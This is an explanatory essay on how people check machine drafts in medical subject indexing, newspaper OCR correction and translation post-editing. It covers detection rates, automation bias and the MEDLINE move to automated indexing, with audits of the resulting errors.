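# What cataloguing, text correction and translation post-editing teach about human review of AI output

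## Checking machine drafts: the three kinds of work and what can be measured

A machine draft is any output that a computer produces for a person to check, such as the subject terms in a library record, the text of a scanned page, a translation or a block of code. The reviewer is the person who checks and corrects it. Language models have spread this division of labour through offices and software teams, but libraries and translation agencies adopted it much earlier. The US National Library of Medicine has offered its indexers machine-suggested terms since 2002, and the National Library of Australia began letting the public correct the text of its scanned newspapers in 2008. Professional translators were working with stored and machine-made sentences before 2002.

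Enough time has therefore passed in these trades to measure how many machine errors reviewers catch, and whether they catch more or fewer over time as the machines improve, but few people measured this directly. Most of the surviving figures are for related things, such as how often people used the machine, how fast they worked or how good the finished text was.

### An indexer, a volunteer and a translator

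Subject indexing means assigning terms from a fixed vocabulary to a document so that searchers can find it. MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, uses the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which had 27,455 main headings in 2015. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) describes how a program called the Medical Text Indexer produces a ranked list of headings from an article's title and abstract, and a human indexer with the full article decides which to use. For example, if an article is about malformed lungs in male rats and the program suggests *Lung*, *Humans* and *Male*, the indexer would remove *Humans*, add *Rats*, and narrow *Lung* to *Lung/abnormalities*.

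That draft included a wrong term and omitted a correct one, and indexing studies score these errors separately. Precision is the share of assigned terms that are correct, recall is the share of correct terms that the machine or person assigned, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If we ignore the narrowing, precision and recall are both two thirds here.

The volunteer corrects text produced by optical character recognition (OCR), the machine conversion of page images into text. *How Good Can It Get?* (Holley, 2009), an account of the Australian newspaper programme by its manager, gives some typical errors. The software turned "the" into "tlie" in one article out of eight, and 30,000 articles contained "Sydnoy", which a search for Sydney will not match. Holley's example of a subtler error is "coal scam" for "coal seam", since "scam" and "seam" are both dictionary words. According to *Text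 Correction*, the help page of the library's search site, Trove, a volunteer selects a line of the transcript, retypes it to match the page image and saves it. The transcript follows the printed page even when the printer made a mistake. If a newspaper spelled the actor Lottie Lyell's name "Lyall", the transcript keeps "Lyall" and the volunteer puts the usual spelling in a separate note.

Post-editing is correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Translators also use a translation memory, which stores earlier translations and suggests one when a new sentence is the same as or similar to a stored source sentence. The suggestion is an exact match if the two source sentences are identical and a fuzzy match if they are only similar. Suppose a German manual has *Das Gerät darf nicht geöffnet werden* and the machine draft reads "The device may be opened". The English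 is fluent but omits the "not". *Re-thinking translation quality* (Mellinger, 2018) follows the international standard for translation services in using "editing" for a check of the translated text alone and "revision" for a check against the original. Editing would miss this error because, unlike "tlie", the missing "not" can be found only by comparing the draft with the German.

### Detection rate, remaining errors and over-editing

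The detection rate is the share of errors in the machine draft that the reviewer finds and corrects. Remaining errors are those still in the text or record after review:

remaining errors = errors in the draft × (1 − detection rate) + errors the reviewer adds

The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose an older translation system leaves 160 errors in a set of manuals. The reviewer corrects 128 of them, a detection rate of 80%, and introduces 4 new ones, so 36 remain. A newer system leaves 40 errors in the same manuals. The reviewer corrects only 24, a rate of 60%, and again introduces 4, so 20 remain. The manuals are better even though the reviewer missed a larger share of the errors. With 40 errors in the draft, detection would have to drop below 20% before the manuals were worse than under the old system. More generally, ignoring added errors, if the share of errors the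 reviewer misses doubles, the text still improves as long as the machine's errors fall by more than half. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) reports a real case in which the final text was better after a change to a newer system.

The arithmetic counts every error equally, but a missing "not" in a safety instruction matters more than a clumsy preposition. Twenty severe errors could do more harm than thirty-six mild ones, so a serious audit would weight errors by severity.

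It also assumes that people agree on what an error is. They mostly do for scanned text, because they can check it against the page image, but indexing is much less clear-cut. In a 1983 study by Funk and Reid, one of the consistency studies that Mork and colleagues collect, human indexers working on the same articles agreed on 48.2% of main headings. The measure divides the terms both people chose by all the terms either chose, so two indexers who each pick ten headings would share six or seven. When a reviewer deletes a machine's term, a colleague might well have kept it. A "detection rate" for indexing therefore partly measures how often the reviewer agrees with whoever supplied the answer key.

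Over-editing is changing machine output that was already acceptable. Mellinger describes a "red-pen" effect, in which people whose job is to detect and correct errors tend to make changes of taste as well. These changes waste time even when they are harmless, and each one could introduce an error. Over-editing also makes edit counts, the easiest measurement, unreliable, because a reviewer who alters thirty sentences in a draft with ten errors may have fixed all ten or none.

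Measuring a reviewer's true detection rate requires knowing which errors were in the draft before the review. One method is to have a careful second person check the draft, though that person will miss things too. The other is to plant known errors in the draft. This gives an exact denominator, but the errors experimenters invent may be easier to spot than those machines make. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cites evidence that planted defects can overstate detection. The machine's own estimate of its reliability cannot replace either method. OCR software gives each character a confidence score from 0 to 9, and Holley found libraries and contractors treating such scores as accuracy, although only a human check can establish whether a character is right.

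### Why reviewers pass errors they could have caught

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people affected by it discount information that contradicts the machine. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An indexer who keeps *Humans* because it was on the list makes an error of commission, and one who fails to add *Rats* because it was not on the list makes an error of omission.

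Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) is the standard review of experiments on automated and decision support systems. It discusses automation bias together with complacency, which occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If this holds for cataloguers and translators, long experience alone will not prevent either problem.

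Findings on complacency and automation bias from cockpit simulators may hold less strongly for cataloguers, text correctors and translators, and the percentages can't be applied directly to their work. A translator who is post-editing has one task, with the original on the screen beside the draft, so there is less of the competition for attention that produces complacency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias also appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. Even the effect of time pressure is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites some experiments in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and others in which they depended on it less.

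Automation bias is also hard to measure when people review machine drafts. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a clean test, which is to count the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then gave way to wrong advice from the machine. That requires the person to answer before seeing the advice, and reviewers seldom do, since they have the draft in front of them from the start. When a translator passes a mistranslated sentence, they may have deferred to the machine, or the sentence may have been hard. To tell these apart, an experimenter would give the same passage to comparable translators with no draft and see how many make the same mistake.

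Lighter checking is not always a fault. *Counting the Bandages* derives the result that a reviewer who over-rates the machine checks less and lets more errors through. But a reviewer who checks less because the machine really has improved may be making good use of the time.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) predates all of these studies and makes a more pessimistic argument. It discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate and gains two new duties, which are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails. Both duties need skill, but automation removes the practice that maintained it. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of the process develops only through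 use and feedback, and it is easy to recall only if the operator recalls it often. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when the system fails, which is when the plant is behaving abnormally and running it takes more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring also poses a logical problem, since management asks operators to judge whether the system is doing the job properly after installing it because it does the job better than they do.

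Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A system could therefore look safe as long as its first monitors stayed in their jobs. And since operators of the most reliable systems intervene least, those systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator.

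Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies fairly directly to reviewers of drafts, at least to those who only approve or amend and no longer do the task from the beginning. Other parts of the argument fit less well. A post-editor, unlike an operator watching a dial that hardly moves, reads every sentence and still composes some while correcting others. Reviewers in these trades can usually stop and look something up, while much of Bainbridge's case rests on emergencies that leave no time to think. The paper also draws on other people's laboratory and industrial studies and does not measure the same operators before and after years of automation, so its claim about generations is a prediction for others to test.

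### Five changes that happen at once

Suppose a translation agency tests its staff in 2016 and finds that they correct 80% of the errors in machine drafts. In 2026 it tests them again on current drafts, and they correct 60%. At least five things could have caused the drop.

- The reviewers learned. An OCR volunteer soon knows to look for "li" where an "h" should be, and a translator gets to know a system's habits in the same way. This pushes detection up, so a fall of twenty points may conceal a larger one.
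- The reviewers lost unaided skill, which is how well a person does the task with no machine draft. This is Bainbridge's mechanism.
- Their trust changed. People with the same skill as before may check less closely after a long run of good drafts, or more closely after one embarrassing failure.
- The machine came to make fewer errors, and different ones. Rarity may itself make errors easier to miss, and the mix matters too.
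- The agency reorganised the work. It may have cut the time allowed per page, replaced senior staff or sent reviewers only the difficult documents. Pay can change as well: Mellinger notes that translators may earn less for editing a proposed sentence than for translating one themselves.

The change in the mix of errors can account for the whole fall, even if the reviewers haven't changed. Suppose the manuals with 160 errors had 120 easy ones, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which they catch half the time. Reviewers would correct 108 easy errors and 20 hard ones, or 80% of the total. If the newer system's 40 errors consist of 10 easy ones and 30 hard ones, equally able reviewers would correct 9 easy errors and 15 hard ones, or 60% of the total.

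The cause matters when the machine does badly, for example on an unfamiliar type of text where it again makes 160 errors of the old kind. If the only change was in the mix of errors, the reviewers will catch 80% as before and miss 32. If they have lost skill or stopped looking closely, and now catch 60% of everything, they will miss 64. The agency can't tell from a before-and-after comparison which of these explanations is true of its reviewers.

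Real records are harder to interpret because several things change at once. Between 2002 and 2014, indexers at the National Library of Medicine who were paid by the article consulted the machine's list more and more often. Over the same period, the list became more accurate, new indexers learned the work with its help, and the library moved some journals to machine-first indexing.

To separate the causes, researchers would need a bank of old drafts with known errors. Every year or two, the same reviewers would correct a sample of these along with drafts from the current system. Any difference between their results on old and new drafts on the same day is due to the machine. If their results on the old drafts change over the years, the reviewers have changed, provided that pay and time per page stay the same in the test sessions. Reviewers would also do some passages without a draft, to track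 their unaided skill. If that skill held steady while they caught fewer errors in the old drafts, trust in the machine would be a likelier explanation than lost skill. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the reviewers that a given draft came from a weak system. Learning and loss of skill can cancel out within one person, so the study would also need a randomly chosen group who kept working without machine drafts. Pay and staffing need a separate comparison. For example, some teams could start a new pay scheme a year before the others.

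Such a study would be expensive, partly because good machines make few errors. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 70% by the usual statistical standards takes about 290 errors in each round of testing, and more in practice because a careless reviewer's misses come in clusters. If a draft has one error in ten pages, each round requires about 2,900 pages. Planting errors would reduce the reading, but as already mentioned, planted errors may be too easy to spot.

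Most of the available evidence is of kinds that are easier to collect. Short experiments measure detection properly, but only on one occasion. In a recent experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults, so they missed defects that produced no visible failure, yet they felt confident. This suggests that reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of detection, but the experiment doesn't show how the same people would do after five years in the job.

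Usage records cover long periods. The MEDLINE record is a good one, but Mork and colleagues studied whether indexers found the machine useful and report no detection rate. Output audits, which sample finished records or texts, measure the errors that remain. Without a count of the errors in the original drafts, no one can calculate what share the reviewers caught. Audits can also be hard to carry out. Holley's library could count the lines and articles that volunteers had corrected and how often they pressed "save", but had difficulty measuring how accurate the corrected text was. Few studies follow the same reviewers for years, and Mellinger found too little research on how revisers behave and perform to draw firm conclusions even about the present.

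## Medical indexers given machine suggestions, 2002 to 2014

A MEDLINE indexer normally read the whole article and assigned headings, and a senior colleague, the reviser, checked the record before the library released it. From 2002 the indexer could also open a list of suggested headings from the Medical Text Indexer. The library counted how often indexers opened the list, and from 2007 it also tracked how well the list matched the headings they assigned. Both figures rose. Improvements to the list explain part of the increase in use, but pay, convenience and training also encouraged it. When indexers copy headings from a list, they also make the list look more accurate than it is.

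### How the program chose headings

The program found candidate headings in two ways. It matched phrases in the title and abstract to concepts in the UMLS Metathesaurus, which groups synonyms from many medical vocabularies, and converted each concept to the closest MeSH heading. It also found similar articles already in MEDLINE and took the headings that indexers had given them. It then merged and ranked the candidates and showed the top ones, usually 25.

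*The NLM Medical Text Indexer*, a 2008 report, describes how the program suggested terms for an article on how the anaesthetic bupivacaine affects calcium channels in hamster heart cells. Concept matching could not produce the heading *Calcium Channels* because the abstract used the abbreviation "Ca channel", which was not in the thesaurus. The heading came from similar articles instead, as must *Lidocaine* and *Procaine*, two other anaesthetics that the abstract never mentions. The program showed 25 headings and two check tags, which are the terms for species, sex and age group that indexers must consider for every article. The human indexer had assigned nine terms, and seven of them were on the list. The other two were *Male* and a heading that the program had found but ranked 49th. Precision was therefore 7/27, or 26%, and recall 7/9, or 78%. The report describes five of the twenty suggestions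 that the indexer had not assigned as useful additions. If they counted as correct, precision would be 44%.

Concept matching also produced some odd errors. In an early trial, reported in *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MetaMap* (Aronson, Marcetich and Port, 1997), articles about drug doses received the heading *Gonorrhea* because the thesaurus listed "dose" as a synonym of gonorrhoea. Six experienced indexers worked on 54 articles in which the suggestions were already in the record. They compared the task to revising a novice's poor work. Many tried to understand and correct the suggestions instead of just taking what they needed, and for some, deleting wrong terms took up the time they had saved on typing. One warned of a "potential disaster" if the indexer was in a hurry or did not know MeSH well.

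For the next trial, in 2002, the library put the suggestions in a separate pane, which indexers could open or ignore, and it kept this arrangement for everyday work. The pane helps prevent wrong headings because a suggestion enters the record only if the indexer selects it, rather than being there already and staying unless someone removes it. It does less to prevent errors of omission.

### The 2002 trial and a misquoted survey

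Ten staff indexers, with experience ranging from less than two years to more than twenty, volunteered for the 2002 trial, and each indexed one journal issue. The National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) reports precision of 0.29 and recall of 0.55. When asked to rate the pane's helpfulness on a scale of 0 to 10, the indexers gave answers across the whole range, with an average of 5.4.

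The indexers also rated 809 highly ranked suggestions that they had not used. They considered about a third of these unrelated to the article and about a third closely related. They usually objected that the closely related terms were too general.

Seeing the list influenced some of the indexers. One reported "considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed". Four added headings after answering a questionnaire about terms they had passed over, which affected five articles. A second look at the machine's terms could therefore change what the indexers recorded, though these additions may well have been improvements. One indexer said that a questionnaire had reminded them of a term they had meant to include.

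Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, misquote this trial. They describe a 2004 survey in which 37% of indexers found the program fully helpful, 53% found it partially helpful and 20% had some concerns, which adds up to 110%. Their source, *The NLM Indexing Initiative's Medical Text Indexer* (Aronson, Mork and colleagues, 2004), reports the 2002 trial and gives the figures as 37%, 53% and 10%. These are shares of answers, not of indexers. After each article, the indexer answered whether the list had covered the article's purpose, and the answers were "yes" for 59 articles, "partially" for 83 and "no" for 16. The only 20% in the 2004 paper is an estimate of the share of MEDLINE articles for which indexers consulted the list. The average score of 5.4 out of 10 is the better summary of what indexers thought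 of the program in 2002.

### Twelve years of use and accuracy

Mork and colleagues report indexers' use of the suggestions for 2002 and 2014, and the suggestions' accuracy for 2007 and 2014. The 2002 trial provides an earlier accuracy figure. Ruiz and Aronson, who surveyed the library's indexers in summer 2007, provide an estimate of use for that year in *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System* (2007).

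| | 2002 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for which indexers consulted the list | 15.75% | about 30% | 62.44% |
| Precision | 0.29 (trial) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.55 (trial) | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.38 (trial, calculated) | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Precision doubled between 2007 and 2014, but recall hardly changed. For an article with 12 headings, about the usual number, the 2007 list of suggestions would have had about 6 of them, plus 14 that the indexer did not want. The 2014 list would have had nearly 7 of them, plus 4 or 5 unwanted ones. The indexer had far fewer wrong terms to reject, but still had to think of more than 5 headings without help.

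Much of the gain in precision came from showing fewer terms. If an article needs 12 terms, a list of 25 can't have a precision above 48%. The developers also built a filter that removed a suggested heading if indexers had not used it for the same journal in the past five years (Demner-Fushman and Mork, 2016, *NLM Medical Text Indexer*). The filter also added headings that nearly all of a journal's articles received.

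Recall was harder to improve because the program did not have the full article. Mork and colleagues give the example of an article whose abstract mentions only "rats" but whose methods section specifies male Sprague-Dawley rats. The indexer would assign *Male*, *Rats* and *Rats, Sprague-Dawley*, but the program could be expected to find only one of the three.

### How often two people agree

All of these scores treat the human record as the correct answer. To find out how far that is justified, researchers compare the program's agreement with an indexer to the agreement between two indexers. Mork and colleagues use the ratio from the previous section, known as Hooper's measure:

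consistency = shared terms ÷ (first party's terms + second party's terms − shared terms)

If a human assigns 12 terms, the program suggests 10 and they share 7, Hooper's consistency measure is 7 ÷ (12 + 10 − 7) = 7/15, or 47%. Precision is 70%, recall is 58% and F1 is 64%. Hooper's measure is lower than F1 unless agreement is complete or absent. Either can be calculated from the other, because F1 equals twice the consistency divided by one plus the consistency.

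The human figures below come from Funk and Reid's 1983 study of 760 articles, and the other two columns come from Mork and colleagues. For first-line journals, the program wrote the first draft and a person corrected it. The library began with 14 of these journals in 2011 and had 230 by 2014.

| Hooper's consistency | Two human indexers, 1983 | Program and human, 2014 | First-line journals, 2014 |
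|---|---|---|---|
| Check tags | 74.7% | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Geographical terms | 56.6% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| Main headings | 48.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
| All of these together | 55.4% | 40.9% | 54.0% |

The human figure of 55.4% converts to an F1 of about 0.71. This is roughly what a competent indexer would have received if the library had scored them in the same way as the program, against a colleague's record, and nearly 30% of their terms would have counted as wrong. The program's 0.58 should therefore be compared with 0.71, not with 1. The comparison is rough, since the human study was three decades older and much smaller, and the vocabulary had changed. Newer human figures are scarce. *MeSH indexing based on automatically generated summaries* (Jimeno-Yepes, Plaza and colleagues, 2013) tested the program on 1,413 articles but had no second human indexing for them.

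A mismatch with the record is often only a difference of judgement, so check tags are a better place to look for errors than main headings. Check tags cover matters of fact, such as whether an experiment used male rats, and indexers agree on them much more often. Researchers could plant wrong check tags to measure how well indexers detect errors, and would have a fairly reliable answer key.

### Why indexers opened the list more often

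Use of the suggestions roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007, while their measured accuracy stayed almost the same. The trial's ten journals were not a random sample, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Still, convenience is a more likely cause of the early growth in use than better suggestions, because after the trial the developers moved check tags to the top of the list and made the list work with the indexers' preferred editing mode.

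Mork and colleagues argue that contract indexers, whom the library paid by the article, would have stopped consulting the list if it had not been useful. This is a reasonable argument that the list saved time, but it doesn't show whether the list saved indexers some typing or some thinking about the article. The count also includes any indexer who asked for the suggestions, even one who rejected them all.

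The 2007 survey suggests that typing was a large part of it. Of the 127 indexers whom Ruiz and Aronson contacted, 48 replied, and 28 of these used the list for at least half of their articles. Among these regular users, 23 called the list useful and one disagreed. But only 6 had confidence in the accuracy of the suggestions, while 14 did not, and 20 said that important subjects were sometimes missing. They mostly used the list to enter terms quickly and to check for headings they had missed. So, by their own account, indexers could rely on the program regularly without trusting it much. The survey probably over-represents the list's users, since the replies imply use for at least about 45% of articles, compared with about 30% in the library as a whole.

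Indexers' opinion of the program seems to have improved by 2014. Mork and colleagues quote an indexer who said that most colleagues now considered it "extremely helpful and overall very accurate". Precision had doubled by then, so greater trust was partly justified. That trust could also have led indexers to check the suggestions less closely, but the library did not measure this.

Use can also rise without anyone changing their habits, if new indexers use the list more than the people they replace. Less experienced indexers did use it more in 2007, and Mork and colleagues note that some experienced ones rarely opened it because they worked faster without it. Indexing staff also had the impression that newcomers became productive sooner with the suggestions, but this evidence is anecdotal and concerns speed rather than quality. *The NLM Medical Text Indexer* warns that junior indexers may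 not have enough training to tell an almost correct suggestion from a correct one. Some supervisors shared this concern and told Ruiz and Aronson that they looked at the list to see whether their indexers were relying on it too heavily. But 19 of the 28 regular users believed that the suggestions had improved their skills. The library would have had to test newcomers without the list to find out who was right.

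### When the answer key copies the machine

If indexers consult a program's suggestions and the library then scores the program against their records, the score can rise because the indexers copied from the suggestions. Suppose an indexer working alone would give an article 12 headings, and the program suggests 10, of which 6 match. Precision is 60%, recall is 50% and Hooper's consistency is 6/16, or 38%. With the suggestions open, the indexer replaces two specific headings with two of the program's broader ones, which makes the record slightly worse. Now 8 match, so precision rises to 80%, recall to 67% and consistency to 8/14, or 57%, although the program has not changed.

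This could have happened in one case in the 2002 trial. For an article about a bowel operation in children, the program suggested *Ostomy*, but the indexer chose the narrower *Enterostomy*. If the indexer had settled for *Ostomy*, the program would have scored higher.

Mork and colleagues reply that their evaluation is unbiased because they excluded articles from first-line journals and indexers used the suggestions at their own discretion.

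They were right to exclude the first-line journals, as a later case shows. In 2015 the library made the program the primary indexer for 51 other journals. Demner-Fushman and Mork report that the program's F1 for these journals had been 0.65 in 2014. Once people were correcting its drafts instead, it was 0.86, although the program's overall F1 had barely moved. In Hooper's terms, this is a rise from 48% to 76%, far above the 55% that two people reached independently in 1983. Special filtering for these journals explains some of the increase, and two people might also agree more than usual on them. But reviewers probably also left many headings that they would not have chosen themselves. This need not be carelessness, since a reviewer who leaves acceptable headings alone is avoiding over-editing. Either way, the corrected record was no longer an independent test of the draft. The first-line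 column in the table above has the same problem, so its near-human figures are not good evidence that the program indexed as well as a person. (The middle column includes the first-line journals too, but they are only 4% of the articles, and removing them would lower the main-heading figure by about half a point.)

The second part of the reply, that indexers didn't have to use the list, is weaker. By 2014 they were opening it for most articles, and an indexer who is free to reject a term can still be influenced by it. The volunteers who changed their records in 2002 were also free to ignore the list. Of the 28 regular users in 2007, 12 agreed that the list encouraged them to use extraneous terms and 8 disagreed.

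Even so, copying can't explain most of the improvement from 2007 to 2014. If indexers had copied many more terms, recall would have risen sharply along with precision, but it rose by less than five points. The main cause must have been the removal of unwanted suggestions. Copying may have had a smaller effect. A shorter list would normally lose some correct terms too, and either better ranking or copying could have made up for that loss.

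A competition called BioASQ, in which entrants' programs index new articles before the library's indexers do, provides another check. In 2013 an entry based purely on machine learning did slightly better than the library's program in most weekly sets, according to Mork and colleagues, although the indexers had never seen that entry's suggestions. If the indexers had been copying heavily from the library's list, the library's program should have had an advantage. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because such programs learn from past records, many of which indexers made with the list open.

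The library's own program also learned from past records. It took headings from similar articles, and its developers retrained the component for the most common check tags every year on the last three years of indexing. If indexers accepted a doubtful heading often enough, the program would be more likely to suggest it again. If they stopped using a heading for a journal, the five-year filter would eventually remove it from the list, and indexers would lose one reminder to consider it.

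The library could have measured copying directly by hiding the list for a random sample of articles, but neither the 1997 trial nor the 2002 trial had a comparison group. The closest substitute is a 1981 study by Marcetich and Schuyler, which predates the program and appears in Mork and colleagues' comparison. Consistency on main headings was 39% for manual indexing and 43% for computer-aided indexing, with 50 articles in each condition. The difference is small, and indexers who see the same suggestions may agree more often without being more accurate.

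Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, compared the program's output with twenty records from 2000. Indexers made those records before the program's suggestions existed, so the program could not have influenced them. But twenty is a small sample, and it can't show what the same indexers would have done if they had seen the suggestions. New articles are little help for such a comparison because the library has since moved to fully automated indexing.

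## Medical indexing after the machine took over

In 2014 the Medical Text Indexer wrote the first draft for only 4% of MEDLINE articles. For the rest, it offered a list that the indexer could ignore. By April 2022 it was indexing every article by itself, and staff checked only some of the results. From then on, the number of errors people caught depended on which records they checked as well as how carefully they checked them.

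### From first drafts to finished records

The change began in 2011 with the first-line journals, for which the program drafted the indexing and people corrected it. Giustini and colleagues say that this arrangement covered 51 journals by 2015, while Mork and colleagues, who ran the program, give 230 for 2014. The figure to use is 230, as the 51 are probably the separate group of journals for which the program became the primary indexer in 2015.

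The later dates come from Krithara, Mork and colleagues' *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* (2023) and from the library's announcements.

| Period | What the program indexed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2020 | First-line journals | Completed and revised every draft |
| 2017–2022 | Journals on trial for automatic indexing | Reviewed every record, using only the title and abstract |
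| 2019–2022 | Eight journals at first, 40% of journals in 2021 | Reviewed a small sample |
| April 2022–April 2024 | All journals, with a rule-based system (MTIA) | Reviewed selected kinds of article and a random sample |
| Since April 2024 | All journals, with a neural network (MTIX) | Review about a third of articles |

The library automated indexing because it could not keep up. In January 2021 it had a backlog of 576,735 articles, and articles that people indexed in full waited an average of 145 days. The program takes less than a day. An article in the backlog has no headings, so a fair comparison accounts for the delay in human indexing as well as its quality.

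Reviewers could detect less during the trial stage from 2017 to 2022 because they saw only the title and abstract, which was also all the program had. Indexers had previously worked from the full article. If a detail such as the animals' sex appeared only in the methods section, a reviewer could not tell that its heading was missing. The library used this stage to judge how each journal would do under automatic indexing, so its evidence was weakest on errors that come from not reading the article.

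### Which records a curator sees

The National Library of Medicine now calls its reviewers curators. At a public question session in February 2024, its staff said that the program indexes a new article within 24 hours and that curators generally finish checking their share within the next two weeks. That share is roughly one third, according to *MTIX* (2024), the library's announcement of the neural system in the NLM Technical Bulletin.

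Curators mostly review publication types that many people search for, such as clinical trials and systematic reviews, and articles on genes and proteins, which the rule-based system handled less well. The library's 2021 plan, which Chen and colleagues quote, also lists "cases of known ambiguity" and random sets of articles. In 2023 the random set was 100 articles a day, drawn from those left after the targeted review.

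MEDLINE gained about 1.28 million articles in 2023, or 3,500 a day. If curators select a third of these, roughly 2,300 remain, and a daily sample of 100 covers about one in 23 of those. An article on hospital management or physiotherapy would therefore usually get no check unless somebody complained. The sample can reveal a common fault within a day or two, but a fault that affects one article in 50,000 would turn up less than once a year.

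*Filtering failure* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2025) provides some evidence of how much curation helps. People who compile systematic reviews often use a filter that discards records with an animal heading but no *Humans* tag, so it can remove a study of people that lacks the tag. Askin and colleagues ran a standard search for randomised trials, took the records from 2021 and 2022 that the filter had discarded, and had two people check whether each one was a human study.

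| | Automated, unchecked | Curated | Fully manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the filter discarded | 4,865 | 3,062 | 2,517 |
| Human studies among them | 205 (4.2%) | 69 (2.3%) | 56 (2.2%) |
| Clinical randomised trials in humans | 67 (1.38%) | 7 (0.23%) | 5 (0.20%) |

Curated records were about as good as manual ones. If the curators' drafts were as faulty as the unchecked records, curators added a little under half of the missing tags overall, and about five in six for clinical trials, which they check on purpose. These are only rough estimates of a detection rate, because curators did not receive a random selection of articles and their drafts may have been better or worse than the others. The figure for trials also depends on only seven curated records.

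Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) tracked the curators' changes directly in *Characterizing curation*. They downloaded all 25,439 records added over five days to PubMed, the search site that includes MEDLINE, and kept downloading them to see what changed. The label on 1,084 records went from "automated" to "curated", and 23% of these gained or lost headings. Another 110 records went from automated to fully human indexing, and the headings changed on all of them. Altogether, about 360 records, or 1.4%, ended up with different headings.

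The 1,194 relabelled records are far fewer than a third of the total, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The total includes PubMed records outside MEDLINE, and a log of this kind would miss any record that was already curated when it was first downloaded. It is also unclear why 77% of the curated records kept the same headings. The drafts may have been good, the curator may have checked only whether the article was a clinical trial, or the curator may have let errors through. To find out, someone would have to re-index a sample of these articles without seeing the existing headings.

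### The 2025 audit

Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, did something similar for records that no curator had reviewed. Their team of medical librarians drew 998 records at random from 20 days in February and March 2023. They excluded 287 that contained too little information or fell outside the clinical health sciences, leaving 711.

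Two librarians assessed each record separately. Each read the title and abstract and listed the concepts they would use to search for the article before seeing the program's headings, so the headings could not influence the list. They then decided whether the headings covered those concepts. Two members of the team settled any disagreements.

The headings were adequate for 377 records (53%) and deficient for 334 (47%). The most common fault, in 307 records (43%), was a missing heading for a significant concept. For example, a Canadian study of flu vaccination after cardiovascular events had no heading for cardiovascular disease. In 68 records the program used a broad heading where a more precise one existed, and in 17 it attached a subheading to the wrong heading.

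The 47% is not MEDLINE's current error rate, because the library has since replaced the rule-based system and the sample left out everything that curators had checked. The study also had no comparison group of human-indexed records. Two indexers in 1983 agreed on only 48% of main headings, so the librarians would surely have faulted some human records too. The librarians were experienced searchers but not trained indexers, and they did not check whether the two people assessing a record had the same concepts in mind.

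Still, the library's own tests support the same conclusion. The rule-based system had a recall of 49%, meaning it missed about half of the headings that human indexers had assigned.

The audit also understates the number of irrelevant headings, because the librarians did not systematically count them. They passed an article on monitoring patients' brain activity for epilepsy even though its headings included *Lupus Erythematosus, Systemic*.

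### Errors that searchers notice

One record in the audit had both an irrelevant heading and a missing one. The article was about an educational video on childhood chronic urticaria, a skin condition. The program assigned *Copper*, probably because the article used "CU" as an abbreviation for the condition, and assigned no heading about education. Someone searching for articles on copper would see at once that this one did not belong, but someone searching under *Patient Education as Topic* would not find it and would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

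This matters because the library relies partly on users to find errors. Its staff said they learn about mistakes from curators, the public and tests against existing records. They said they read and answer every report from the public, and that many of these reports had helped them correct systematic errors. For example, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin report that the phrase "red flags" no longer produces the heading *Emblems and Insignia*, and "sex assigned at birth" no longer produces *Infant*.

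Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, searched systematically for visible errors of this kind. In June 2024 Wilson retrieved all 1,705 records that the program had indexed under *Malus*, the genus of apple trees, without a curator's review. The heading was wrong in 135 of them (7.9%). Of these, 80 used a figure of speech, such as "bad apples" or "comparing apples to apples". Another 50 contained a name or technical term, including 23 mentions of Apple, the company. Four involved acronyms, and one referred to Isaac Newton.

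Only 29 of the wrong records were published in 2022, among more than a million articles indexed that year. The daily sample included one in 23 unselected articles, so curators would have come across an error like this about once a year. Someone searching for articles on apples would see all the wrong records at once, so users are well placed to catch rare errors like this.

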